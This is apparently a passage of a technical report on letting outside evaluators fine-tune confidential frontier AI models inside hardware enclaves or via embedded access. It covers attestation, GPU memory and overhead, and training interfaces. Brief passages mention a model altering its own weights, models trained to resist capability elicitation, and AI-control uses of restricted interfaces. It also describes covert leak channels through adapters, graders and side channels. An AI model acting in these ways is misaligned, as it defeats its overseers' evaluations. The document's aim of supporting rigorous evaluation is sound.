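The most important departure from the plan was that some of the code that handled AVERI's prompts was neither read by AVERI nor checked by software. Google was supposed to write its inference code using open-source components, so that AVERI could read it or at least have software check the hidden parts, but Google's engineers judged it too much work to remove all the proprietary components. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

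The attestation also had weaknesses. An outsider can check which code a software fingerprint came from by rebuilding the program from its public source code and comparing fingerprints. This wasn't possible for the enclave's operating system because, although its source is open, Google's private signing keys go into each build, so nobody else can reproduce one exactly. Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation report.

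Google therefore owned the model, operated the cloud and checked the attestation, so AVERI had to rely on Intel, Nvidia and Google's good faith. That may be reasonable for a safety benchmark and a company that volunteered for the test, but an evaluator that distrusted the owner would want to use another provider's cloud and verify the attestation itself.

### Why the Gemini test does not show that training would work

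The Gemini test ran only inference, and the paper describes no training run. In principle, the parties could approve a training program in step 6, as they did the inference code, but several things would become harder.

Fine-tuning would probably leave the owner with more code to hide, since developers treat their training methods as secrets and Google already found its inference code too difficult to open up fully. The enclave would also have to keep running between training and testing, or save the new weights in encrypted form, whereas the existing procedure doesn't need to preserve anything after producing the answers.

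Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help with testing very advanced models, because if a model tried to alter its own weights, the enclave's fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would stop. Applied strictly, this rule would also stop an evaluator's fine-tuning. Using an adapter can avoid this problem, since the enclave can apply the rule to the original weights and exempt the small added file.

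Human effort could be the larger obstacle. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing, were the main bottleneck. They worked with one fixed set of prompts, but an evaluator who is fine-tuning a model often wants to change the settings after seeing the first results. If both sides had to review every change, the 30 runs of a careful test could take months.

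### Evaluators inside the company

The rival solution relies less on cryptography and more on embedded evaluators, who work on the company's premises, use its equipment and see confidential material under agreed rules. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper whose lead author is also Charnock, argues that this allows deeper and more flexible assessments while keeping the material under stronger security controls. It recommends that assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months.

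Anthropic started first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR was receiving "employee-like access". The company said it can't publish all safety-relevant information because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and report their conclusions. METR sent six people. Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace and can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

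OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more details, as do the passages of OpenAI's announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

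| Evaluator and host | Team or duration | Access described in public |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | "Employee-like", with company equipment and internal tools |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, and tools and computing power for its own tests |
| METR at OpenAI | Not stated | Answers from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with related records |
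| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected internal evaluations and many transcripts |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | Analysis of models' internals |

None of these descriptions mentions fine-tuning, though some are loose enough that they might allow it. An Anthropic employee may well be able to train a model, but an outsider can't tell from "employee-like" whether METR's six people can. OpenAI's description of METR's work includes "elicitation experiments", which could cover training, but the access it then lists involves sampling from checkpoints, meaning getting answers from them.

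Transluce's terms are the clearest. They let its staff run some of their own tools and tests on the available models, but they don't list fine-tuning. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so if it asks to fine-tune a model, the public should eventually learn whether OpenAI agreed.

The purpose of these assessments partly explains the omission. OpenAI says the first ones focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Evaluators mainly need records to find out whether a model misbehaved during its training. They have much more reason to fine-tune it when they want to know the most dangerous thing it could do.

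Embedded evaluators have also had less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. He had pledged "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but reached the same conclusion, and Transluce states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

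Even with generous access, an evaluator may be unable to publish its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and indicate which findings depended on the missing material. Readers can still learn a good deal from such a report if they trust METR, but they have little evidence with which to check its findings.

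### Why embedding is harder between hostile states

Embedding works when the owner will let the evaluator's staff into the building. OpenAI reviews and approves each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. A company or government would be unlikely to approve inspectors sent by a hostile state, and if it picked the inspectors itself, that state would have little reason to believe them.

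The owner also can't make people forget what they have seen. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies could accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. A hostile government's inspectors might pass on what they learn deliberately, and redacting their public report would not stop them from briefing their government in private.

This arrangement also exposes the evaluator's secrets. OpenAI provides the devices, infrastructure and computing power for Transluce's visit, so any test Transluce brings has to run on OpenAI's equipment. This is tolerable for a study of how a model behaves, but a government using classified demonstrations of a weapons task would be giving them to the party it wanted to keep them from.

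Resolving disagreements would also be difficult. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but two hostile states would need an authority that both accepted. Petrie and colleagues' doubts about finding a neutral inspector apply equally to finding a neutral judge.

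## Can a very large model be trained inside an enclave?

Two hostile states that can't agree on an inspector could use an enclave instead, but only if the model fits inside it. The Gemini test needed a single GPU. A model with a trillion parameters fills most of an eight-GPU server before any training starts. An evaluator who trains only an adapter can stay within that server, which today's confidential hardware supports. Training every weight takes many servers, and Nvidia's current enclaves work much less well across servers than within a single server.

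### How much memory training needs

Full fine-tuning with Adam usually uses mixed precision. The program does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which is faster, but keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight because many of the changes are too small to register in 16 bits. For each parameter it stores:

| Item | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 |
| Precise copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 |
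| Adam's two running averages, 32-bit | 8 |
| **Total** | **16** |

The trillion parameters in the running example therefore need 16 terabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200 GPU has 141 gigabytes, so training would take at least 114 GPUs, or 15 servers with eight GPUs each. An optimiser that keeps one running average instead of two would cut the total to 12 terabytes, which still requires at least 86 GPUs.

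Adapter training also needs 16 bytes per parameter, but only for the 105 million parameters it trains, which comes to 1.7 gigabytes. The original weights take up 1 terabyte. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, which leaves about 126 gigabytes, or 16 per GPU.

Most of the remaining memory holds activations, the values each layer produces. To compute the gradient for an adapter in an early layer, the program has to trace the error back through all the later layers, including the frozen ones, and it needs their activations to do so. If the model has 60 layers that each pass on 8,192 numbers per token, storing only the input to each layer takes about 2 gigabytes for one 2,000-token demonstration. The program can recompute everything else when needed, which slows the run. So the model fits on eight H200s, but only with small batches.

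Newer servers have more GPU memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports 183 gigabytes usable on each B200 with confidential mode on. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports 267 gibibytes, or about 287 gigabytes, on each B300.

| Eight-GPU server | Total memory | Left over with the 1 TB model | Left over with Kimi K3 (1.4 TB) |
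|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1.13 TB | 126 GB | Does not fit |
| B200 | 1.46 TB | 462 GB | 62 GB |
| B300 | 2.29 TB | 1.29 TB | 890 GB |

Reinforcement learning also needs memory for the attempts in progress. It often needs the original model's probabilities, to penalise the trained model for drifting too far from them. With an adapter, the program can compute those probabilities by switching the adapter off, so it doesn't need a second terabyte of memory for another copy of the model.

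### Why it helps to stay within one server

The GPUs in a server exchange data with each other over a fast Nvidia connection called NVLink, with the server's main processor (CPU) over a slower one called PCIe, and with other servers over a network. An operator with access to the machine could tap any of these links, so an enclave that spans several chips has to protect them. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) explains how this protection differs between Nvidia's Hopper generation and the newer Blackwell.

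| Link | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU to GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU to GPU in one server | Unencrypted, with the GPUs fenced off as a group | Encrypted |
| Server to server | Through the CPUs | Through the CPUs |

In confidential mode, the CPU encrypts data for the GPU and places it in a shared staging area, known as a bounce buffer. The GPU then fetches the data and decrypts it. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU on this route, while Verma and Drean measured over 55 without confidential mode.

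In ordinary training clusters, each GPU sends data straight to the network, bypassing the CPU. According to Asad and Grunseid, confidential mode blocks this, so data for another server has to go from the GPU to the CPU, then to the other server's CPU, and then to its GPU.

How much this matters depends on how the program divides the model. If each server holds different layers, only activations have to pass between servers. In the running example, each transfer moves 33 megabytes per demonstration and takes a few milliseconds. Another common method spreads every layer over all the servers and gathers the weights when they are needed. Each server would then have to fetch nearly 2 terabytes of 16-bit weights through its eight GPU channels at least twice per training step, and each fetch would take over 20 seconds. Full fine-tuning across 15 enclaves may therefore be possible with the first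 method, but this conclusion rests only on arithmetic, and Asad and Grunseid did not include traffic between servers in their measurements.

Nvidia's documents describe support for one server at a time. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives a limit of eight GPUs for the B200 and B300 systems. *Supported Platforms*, which covers Nvidia's confidential containers, lists Hopper and Blackwell GPUs and requires all the GPUs on a machine to belong to the same confidential virtual machine. The owner and evaluator compartments therefore can't split the eight GPUs between separate virtual machines. If the evaluator's grader is a large model, it will need a second server or have to share the owner's virtual machine.

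The next generation, Vera Rubin, should raise the limit from one server to one rack. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 at the 2026 CES trade show as a system that encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia describes it as a single security domain and says on its platform page that the chips are in full production. If each Rubin GPU has at least as much memory as a B300, a rack has about 20 terabytes, enough for the 16 terabytes that full fine-tuning needs.

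Whether two rivals could use such a rack is less clear. At the CC Summit (2026), an industry conference in June, Nvidia scheduled a talk on its "multi-node solution for CC" and the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one trusted system. Nvidia also offers several versions of confidential computing, which protect against different people. In the bare-metal version, aimed at AI companies with dedicated machines, Nvidia states that the tenant's own host software and administrators "remain trusted". That suits an owner who fears its cloud provider, but not an evaluator who fears the owner, because the owner would be the tenant. The evaluator needs the virtual-machine version, which also shuts out the software that runs the host.

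### How much slower confidential training is

Workshop Labs, a company that offers private fine-tuning, reports the lowest overhead: under 10%, or 11 extra minutes on a two-hour run. The company measured its own product and extrapolated the figure from short runs. Customers of the product, Silo, send in sensitive data to train open-weight models. Silo's enclaves come from Tinfoil (2026), whose software lets a customer check them against a public log.

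Silo is still the closest precedent for the running example. Verma and Drean, who work at Tinfoil, mention working with Workshop Labs to measure post-training of Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, on several Hopper GPUs. But the weights of these models are public, so Silo only has to keep the customer's data secret, while an evaluation of a confidential model must also protect the weights.

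Other measurements are higher. The table converts them all to the extra time on a run that would take two hours without confidential mode.

| Measured by | GPUs | Training | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop Labs | Not stated | Open-weight models | 11 min |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 13 min |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 16 min |
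| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | The same model, 8-bit | 29 min |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 26 min |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 32 min |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 51 min |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 57 min |

Asad and Grunseid also work for a company that sells confidential computing, so none of these figures comes from a disinterested party. But because Tinfoil has a commercial reason to report low overheads, the high ones it reports are more believable.

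Unfortunately, confidential mode slows LoRA the most, and LoRA is the kind of training that fits in one server. Confidential mode hardly slows the arithmetic inside a GPU, but it adds a delay whenever a command or piece of data crosses a protected link. Verma and Drean found that launching a calculation on a B300 took 3.5 times as long. LoRA does less arithmetic in each step but needs nearly as many commands, so the delays take up a larger share of the time. Bigger batches would help if there is enough memory for them.

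Even the worst slowdown is manageable for an evaluator. In a careful test of 30 two-hour runs, it would add 57 minutes to each run, or about 28 hours in total. The legal agreements and code review that slowed the Gemini test are likely to take much longer.

An earlier academic study had far more discouraging results, but its figures don't apply to Blackwell. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that each training step took 8.68 times as long on average with four GPUs, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters. Nvidia had not yet released drivers for this kind of training, so the researchers imitated the encryption with their own software. Blackwell encrypts NVLink in hardware and, in Verma and Drean's tests, kept 89% of its normal bandwidth for large transfers.

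The explanation that Lee and colleagues give is still useful. In the method they studied, each GPU has its own copy of the model and they all combine their gradients after each batch. With n GPUs and k rounds of combining, each GPU performs

4 × k × (n − 1)

encryption and decryption operations per step. GPT-2-XL needed 142 rounds, which makes 1,704 operations on four GPUs. When the researchers packed the gradients into fewer, larger messages, the slowdown fell from 41.6 times to about 3. An adapter's gradients are only 210 megabytes in the running example, so they would fit in a handful of messages. A model too large for one GPU also has to pass activations between GPUs, however, and an adapter doesn't reduce that traffic.

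Much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts, so the overhead of inference matters too. It varies widely with the software. Asad and Grunseid reduced it to 1 to 3% with programs adapted to confidential mode, and Nvidia's published tests on the B300 show a loss of 1 to 7.5%. With an unadapted program, Verma and Drean found that Kimi K2.6 took more than twice as long per token when handling one request at a time and about 1.5 times as long with 32 at once. An evaluator should therefore use adapted software and run many attempts at once.

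*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. Many cloud services manage their machines with a system called Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its contents. EnclaveX releases decryption keys only to a particular program, after checking its fingerprint, and disables the functions that copy out memory. The researchers designed it for training and fine-tuning as well as inference, but tested only inference, with an 8-billion-parameter model on one H200. Confidential mode cut throughput by 35 to 63%, and EnclaveX caused no measurable further slowdown. Attestation took 1.2 seconds.

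Their tests also show how unfinished the tools are. The machine was a pre-production model whose attestation Intel's library couldn't verify, so the researchers skipped that check. They also skipped checking GPU measurements that their verification software didn't recognise. Parties who really distrusted each other would need both checks.

### What the evaluator loses by training only an adapter

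LoRA probably loses little compared with full fine-tuning in a test the size of the running example. Thinking Machines saw LoRA fall behind once the training data filled the adapter's capacity, and the 500 demonstrations come nowhere near that. Reinforcement learning needs even less capacity, because each attempt supplies only about one bit of information. The 16,000 attempts supply about 2 kilobytes in total, and the adapter is 210 megabytes.

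More seriously, the adapter may also need to cover the model's expert blocks, which hold most of its parameters. If all trillion parameters were in 8,192-by-8,192 matrices, a rank-16 adapter on every matrix would have 3.9 billion parameters. With its gradients and optimiser state, it would need 62 gigabytes, half the spare memory on eight H200s. A lower rank on the experts would shrink the adapter, and it would fit easily on a B300 server.

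The evidence also comes from much smaller models that hadn't been trained to resist elicitation. Such training might make changes that a small adapter can't undo, and the evaluator would see only a low score. The evaluator could check for this by trying both an adapter and full fine-tuning on a smaller model from the same owner, prepared in the same way. At 16 bytes per parameter, eight B300s can hold up to about 140 billion parameters for full fine-tuning, less whatever the activations need. Verma and Drean trained all 70 billion parameters of Llama on such a server. If the adapter draws out as much ability as full fine-tuning does in the smaller model, the evaluator has more reason to trust it in the larger one.

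### What the hardware cannot guarantee

All of these measurements are relevant only if the enclave keeps its contents secret. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concludes that the technology makes attacks harder but is "not secure enough" against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. ANSSI advises anyone facing that threat to avoid shared machines run by providers they can't trust, and to use confidential computing as an extra layer of protection on dedicated hardware.

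One physical weakness is that, although an enclave encrypts data on its way between chips, a GPU works on unencrypted data in the memory inside its own package. Nvidia's design relies on the assumption that nobody can get into that package. This is reasonable for a cloud customer worried about a dishonest employee, but a state can keep the machine for months in a well-equipped laboratory.

Side channels are another risk. They are clues that leak from a computation without anyone reading its memory, such as how long each operation takes or how much data crosses a link. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's confidential mode disables precise timers and performance-tracing tools to limit these leaks. But Lee and colleagues note that Nvidia's threat model excludes side-channel attacks, and EnclaveX's does too. Training may be more exposed than a short test because it repeats similar calculations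 on the same weights and demonstrations many times, giving an observer more chances to measure them. The sizes of encrypted messages could also reveal something about the model's architecture, which the owner may want to hide.

The chips are hard to check. Gloria Z (2026), who studied enclaves for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers this the biggest obstacle to using them in international agreements (*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*). Attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip's manufacturer. Nvidia and Intel are American companies, so a Chinese evaluator testing an American model would have to trust that the US government had not obtained a signing key or arranged for a hidden flaw in the chip. A Chinese-made chip would give an American evaluator the same problem.

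When the host is a rival state, the secrets most at risk depend on where the machine is. If the owner hosts it, the owner already has the weights, so a successful attack exposes the evaluator's demonstrations and test. If the evaluator hosts it, a successful attack exposes the weights, which are probably worth far more. Few owners would accept that risk while ANSSI's assessment stands. A site guarded by both sides, with dedicated machines, seals and cameras, would make a physical attack much harder to hide. Both sides would still have to trust the chips, and either could stop the test by cutting the power.

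## How can the evaluator's training code act on weights it cannot see?

Even if the model fits in an enclave, the owner and evaluator still have to agree on a program to train it. The program has to handle the owner's weights and the evaluator's demonstrations at the same time, and each side will probably supply part of the code. Each needs to know that the other's code is safe, but may not want to show its own.

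The owner and evaluator can use a single script that both have read. Alternatively, each side can hide parts of its code while software checks the hidden parts. A third option is to keep the evaluator's code in its own compartment, away from the weights, and have it direct the training by sending commands.

### A script that both sides have read

*Citadel* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2021) describes how a shared script works when a technology company has a model and hospitals or banks have the data. Each party encrypts its files and uploads them to ordinary storage. An enclave starts with the training code that everyone has approved. Each party checks the attestation and sends its decryption key to the enclave, which loads the files and trains the model. The company downloads the trained model, and the enclave shuts down without releasing the data. An evaluation would follow the same steps,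 except that the enclave would run the evaluator's test on the trained model instead of letting the company download it.

This protects the weights and demonstrations if the reviewers are careful, but it doesn't protect anyone's methods. Zhang and colleagues object that a shared script exposes the optimiser, the schedule for the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) and any special treatment of the gradients. An evaluator would also have to reveal its loss function and grader.

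Both sides can hide more by moving secrets out of the code and into data files. The code that Zhang and colleagues share with data holders contains placeholders for the weights and settings, and the real values arrive only after attestation. An evaluator could use placeholders for its learning rate and prompts too. However, placeholders can't hide a procedure. They could hide most of a grader that compares answers with a secret list, but little of one that checks whether an attack worked on a simulated network, because that grader is mostly code.

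A shared script is therefore a good choice for using a public library to train an adapter on demonstrations, since the method is well known and only the demonstrations are secret. It doesn't suit an owner whose model depends on proprietary software, as Gemini did in Google's test.

### Hidden code built from approved functions

Trask and colleagues argue that a reviewer can trust code without reading all of it. Every program consists of functions, which consist of smaller functions. A company's secret is how it combines these functions, but the smallest ones are operations everyone knows, such as adding two tables of numbers. If none of these operations can send data out of the enclave, or write it somewhere it will later leave from, no combination of them can either. The reviewer then only needs to know that the hidden code uses nothing else.

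A program called syft-restrict checks the hidden parts of the code against a list of approved functions, or allow-list, and the other party sees the result before approving the code. For a model written with the PyTorch library, the list could include the function that adds tables of numbers but not one that opens a network connection. The list for the evaluator's hidden code must also exclude functions that would reveal the owner's secrets.

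Approval alone is weak protection. According to GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), PySyft versions up to 0.9.5 did not check submitted code for dangerous operations and ran approved code inside the server's own process without proper isolation. If a reviewer missed one dangerous line, the code's author could have gained control of the server. The Gemini test used a later version, 0.10.

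An allow-list is less protective during training than during inference, because training can also leak data through the weights. If the owner's hidden training code can read the demonstrations, it could encode their text as numbers and add those numbers to the adapter, using only multiplication and addition. The adapter in the running example could hold the full text many times over. If the owner ever obtained the adapter, it could recover the demonstrations, even though no function on the list had accessed the network.

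Results can also leak the weights. A hidden grader could ignore the model's answers and report a few digits of the owner's weights as the score. A score from 0 to 500 carries only 9 bits, so 30 runs would leak at most 270 bits of a terabyte model, but transcripts could leak megabytes. An allow-list therefore works for training only if the trained weights never leave the enclave and the parties limit the size of the results.

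PySyft can enforce some limits of this kind. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* describes rules that tie a function to a particular dataset or let it run only once, though people also have to review the code. Under a run-once rule, a careful fine-tuning test with 30 runs would need 30 approvals, unless the rule were loosened.

### Chiron and Citadel

Two older systems were designed to let one party train a model with secret methods on another party's secret data. They differ on whether hidden code should ever have access to the data.

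*Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018) lets hidden training code run on private data but confines the code. It is designed for a cloud company that trains models for customers without revealing how. The company's code runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment inside the enclave. Before the code can read the customer's data, the sandbox cuts off its access to the network and storage. After that, the code can make only a few kinds of request, such as to define a model, train it on a batch of data or test it. Public software outside the sandbox carries out the training.

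This blocks the obvious ways for hidden code to leak data but leaves some subtle ones. Chiron spreads training over several enclaves, and the cloud company can see when they exchange messages even though it can't read them. Chiron therefore makes the enclaves send messages of a fixed size at a fixed rate. The paper acknowledges that hidden code could still leak "dozens of bits" through, for example, the number of training rounds or the total running time. Over 30 runs this might add up to a hundred bytes or so, which is very little compared with 4 megabytes of demonstrations but enough to leak an encryption key, so hidden code should never handle keys.

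Chiron also protects secrets in the weights by encrypting the finished model with a key that only the customer has, so the company can't search the model for the customer's data. In an evaluation, though, the key would have to stay inside the enclave, because an evaluator with both the key and the encrypted file would have the owner's model.

Zhang and colleagues think confinement isn't enough, because hidden code could compress the data, disguise it, and send it out through a permitted channel. Their system, Citadel, lets code see the data only if the data's holder has read that code. This open code computes the gradients in one set of enclaves. The company's secret code runs in a separate enclave, which receives the combined gradients and updates the model.

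Gradients can reveal the data behind them, so Citadel hides each data holder's contribution. A trusted enclave creates random masks that add up to zero and gives one to each training enclave, which adds it to its gradient. If two gradients are 3 and 5 and the masks are 7 and −7, the secret code receives 10 and −2. These still add up to 8, so training works as before. Citadel can also have the training enclaves add up their gradients among themselves before sending the total.

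Neither method helps much in an evaluation, because there is only one data holder. The masks would hide the individual batches, but the total would still be the gradient of the evaluator's own demonstrations. Citadel's division of labour is more useful, because an owner with a secret optimiser could run it in a separate compartment that receives the gradients but not the demonstrations.

| System | Largest model tested | Extra training time | Other cost |
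|---|---|---|---|
| Chiron | 6 million parameters | 4–20% on a small image dataset | With eight enclaves, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 86.7%, or to 81.1% when they exchanged updates less often |
| Citadel | 15.9 million parameters | 9–73% | None expected in accuracy |

Hunt and colleagues also report a 16% slowdown on a larger image dataset, although their table of training times shows no slowdown. They estimated part of the overhead because the processors they needed weren't on sale yet. Both systems ran on ordinary processors with little more than 100 megabytes of protected memory, and the trillion-parameter model in the running example is over 60,000 times larger than Citadel's largest model. These timings are therefore weak evidence of how fast training would run in a modern GPU enclave.

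### A training interface

If the evaluator's code never ran alongside the weights, nobody would have to check what either kind of hidden code does to them. A training interface makes this possible because the evaluator only sends commands, and the owner's software carries them out.

Thinking Machines has sold access to an interface of this kind since October 2025. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* describes a service for fine-tuning public models of 1 billion to more than 1 trillion parameters with LoRA. Customers write a short program that runs on an ordinary computer and uses four main commands:

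- *forward_backward* sends training examples and computes the gradients.
- *optim_step* uses the gradients to update the adapter.
- *sample* gets answers from the model.
- *save_state* saves a checkpoint.

The evaluator's compartment doesn't need a GPU to send these commands, so the owner's virtual machine can have all eight of the server's GPUs, as Nvidia's current systems require.

Tinker also accepts loss functions that the customer has written, without the service having to see them. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains the procedure. The server first returns the log-probability ℓₜ of each target token t, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The customer's program uses these to compute its own loss L and works out how L would change with each of them:

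gₜ = ∂L/∂ℓₜ

It sends the numbers gₜ back, and the server trains the model on a simpler loss, S = Σ gₜℓₜ, treating each gₜ as a constant. For any weight w,

∂S/∂w = Σ gₜ · ∂ℓₜ/∂w = ∂L/∂w

so the model receives exactly the same gradient as it would have from the secret loss. This takes 1.5 times as much computation as a built-in loss and up to three times as long. It works only for losses based on log-probabilities. An evaluator who wants to reward a pattern in the model's activations can't use it, because the activations never cross.

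A newer feature, still in early testing, runs the customer's loss on the server in a single pass. According to Thinking Machines' *ServiceClient*, Tinker converts the function into a series of mathematical operations and rejects it if it needs more than PyTorch and Python's standard mathematics library. The function also cannot branch on the data or bring in tables of numbers from outside. This commercial feature is similar to the allow-list, but the owner's side would receive the loss function, so an evaluator with a secret loss should use the slower method.

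Tinker wasn't built for two parties who distrust each other. Customers send the service readable training examples and can download the trained weights, so an owner would have to remove the export commands. The interface keeps the evaluator's code away from the weights, but the owner's software still has to read the demonstrations and could misuse them. An evaluator would therefore need the owner's compartment to be confined, much as Chiron confines hidden code.

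An owner wouldn't have to build everything from scratch. Together AI's *API Reference* lists nearly the same commands for training either an adapter or all the weights. AgentScope's *Chat Supervised Fine-Tuning (SFT)* describes TuFT, a server that accepts Tinker's commands and runs on the user's own GPUs. Its example used only two GPUs, so a trillion-parameter model would need much more work. That work may also benefit owners, since Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* suggests that AI companies could use such interfaces so that fewer of their own researchers, human or AI, have direct access to a model.

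### One supervised step

Suppose the evaluator in the running example trains on 10 of its 500 demonstrations at a time. Each has 2,000 tokens, 500 for the task and 1,500 for the answer. Counting 4 bytes for every number, one step with Tinker's commands looks like this:

| Message | Contents | Size | Code that receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forward-backward | The tokens, the correct next token at each position, and a 0 or 1 to show whether to train on it | 240 KB | Owner's compartment |
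| 2. Reply | A log-probability for each token, and the total loss | 80 KB | Evaluator's compartment |
| 3. Optimiser step | The learning rate and five other settings | 24 bytes | Owner's compartment |
| 4. Reply | A few summary figures | Under 100 bytes | Evaluator's compartment |

The 0s and 1s limit the training to the answer, so the model doesn't also learn to write the task. Between messages 1 and 2, the owner's software runs the model and computes the 210-megabyte gradient. The gradient, the adapter and the optimiser state all stay in the owner's compartment. If the compartments work as intended, neither side's staff can read any of the messages, and the machine's operator sees only encrypted traffic.

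Fifty steps cover all the demonstrations once. Over those steps, the evaluator's program sends 12 megabytes to the owner's compartment and receives 4 megabytes back. It then saves the adapter under a name and uses that name to ask the trained model the test questions.

Tinker's documentation isn't entirely clear about what message 2 returns. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* mentions "gradients" in its description of the reply. The older *API Reference* lists only metrics and a general field for tables of numbers, which contains log-probabilities in the published examples. An owner would have to define the field precisely. The owner could also reduce message 2 to the total loss, which takes 4 bytes, but this would rule out secret loss functions. The choice depends on how much the log-probabilities and losses disclose about the model.

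### One reinforcement learning step

Reinforcement learning needs more traffic because the model's attempts have to reach the evaluator's grader. Moving the grader into the owner's compartment would avoid the extra traffic but expose the grader to the owner's software. In this example, the model makes 32 attempts at each of 10 tasks, with the same lengths as before.

| Message | Contents | Size | Code that receives it |
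|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sample | 10 tasks and the sampling settings | 20 KB | Owner's compartment |
| 2. Reply | 320 attempts, with a log-probability for each token | 3.8 MB | Evaluator's compartment |
| 3. Forward-backward | The tasks and attempts, the log-probabilities from message 2, and a training signal for each token | 10 MB | Owner's compartment |
| 4. Reply | Newly computed log-probabilities | 2.6 MB or more | Evaluator's compartment |
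| 5. Optimiser step | Six settings | 24 bytes | Owner's compartment |
| 6. Reply | A few summary figures | Under 100 bytes | Evaluator's compartment |
| 7. Save for sampling | A name for the new version | Under 100 bytes | Owner's compartment |
| 8. Reply | The location of the new version | Under 100 bytes | Evaluator's compartment |

The grader scores the model's attempts between messages 2 and 3. Suppose it gives 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 32 attempts at a task are correct, so the average reward is 0.125. The evaluator's program subtracts this average from each reward to get the training signal, called the advantage. It is 0.875 for the correct attempts and −0.125 for the others. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the others slightly less likely. The next step samples from the updated model, so the owner's compartment has to make the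 new version available after each update.

This division of labour already works in ordinary commercial use. The program retrain runs reinforcement learning through Tinker while the dataset and reward scoring stay on the user's computer, according to retrain's documentation.

Message 3 is mostly waste because it returns attempts that came from the owner's compartment. The owner's software could instead keep the attempts, number them and wait for a reward for each. Sending only the 320 rewards would shrink message 3 from 10 megabytes to 1.3 kilobytes. Message 2 could then contain plain text without log-probabilities, which would take up about 1.9 megabytes. Tinker already does something similar for one of its training methods: its server keeps data about each attempt, and the customer's program refers to it by an identifier. The drawback is that the evaluator would have to use one of the owner's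 built-in losses.

Some tasks take many rounds. In a hacking exercise, the model issues a command, a simulated computer in the evaluator's compartment runs it, and the output goes back to the model in its next prompt. The evaluator's compartment therefore runs code written by a model that is learning to hack, so it needs strong isolation from the internet for safety as well as secrecy.

Going through all 500 tasks once produces 16,000 attempts, or 24 million tokens of the model's writing. A rival could train its own model on them, so the owner has good reason to let only the agreed results leave the evaluator's compartment.

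### Secrets in the owner's training software

An interface hides most of the owner's software, including the kernels (the low-level programs that run each calculation on a GPU) and how it divides the model among GPUs. But Tinker's commands would still reveal several things about a confidential model.

The most obvious disclosure is the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Tinker gives it to customers because they have to send their examples as token numbers. Tinker also reports an identifier for the model's architecture. Disclosing these details is harmless for a public model, but an owner with a secret tokeniser could accept plain text and convert it inside its own compartment. The evaluator would then mark where each answer begins instead of labelling every token.

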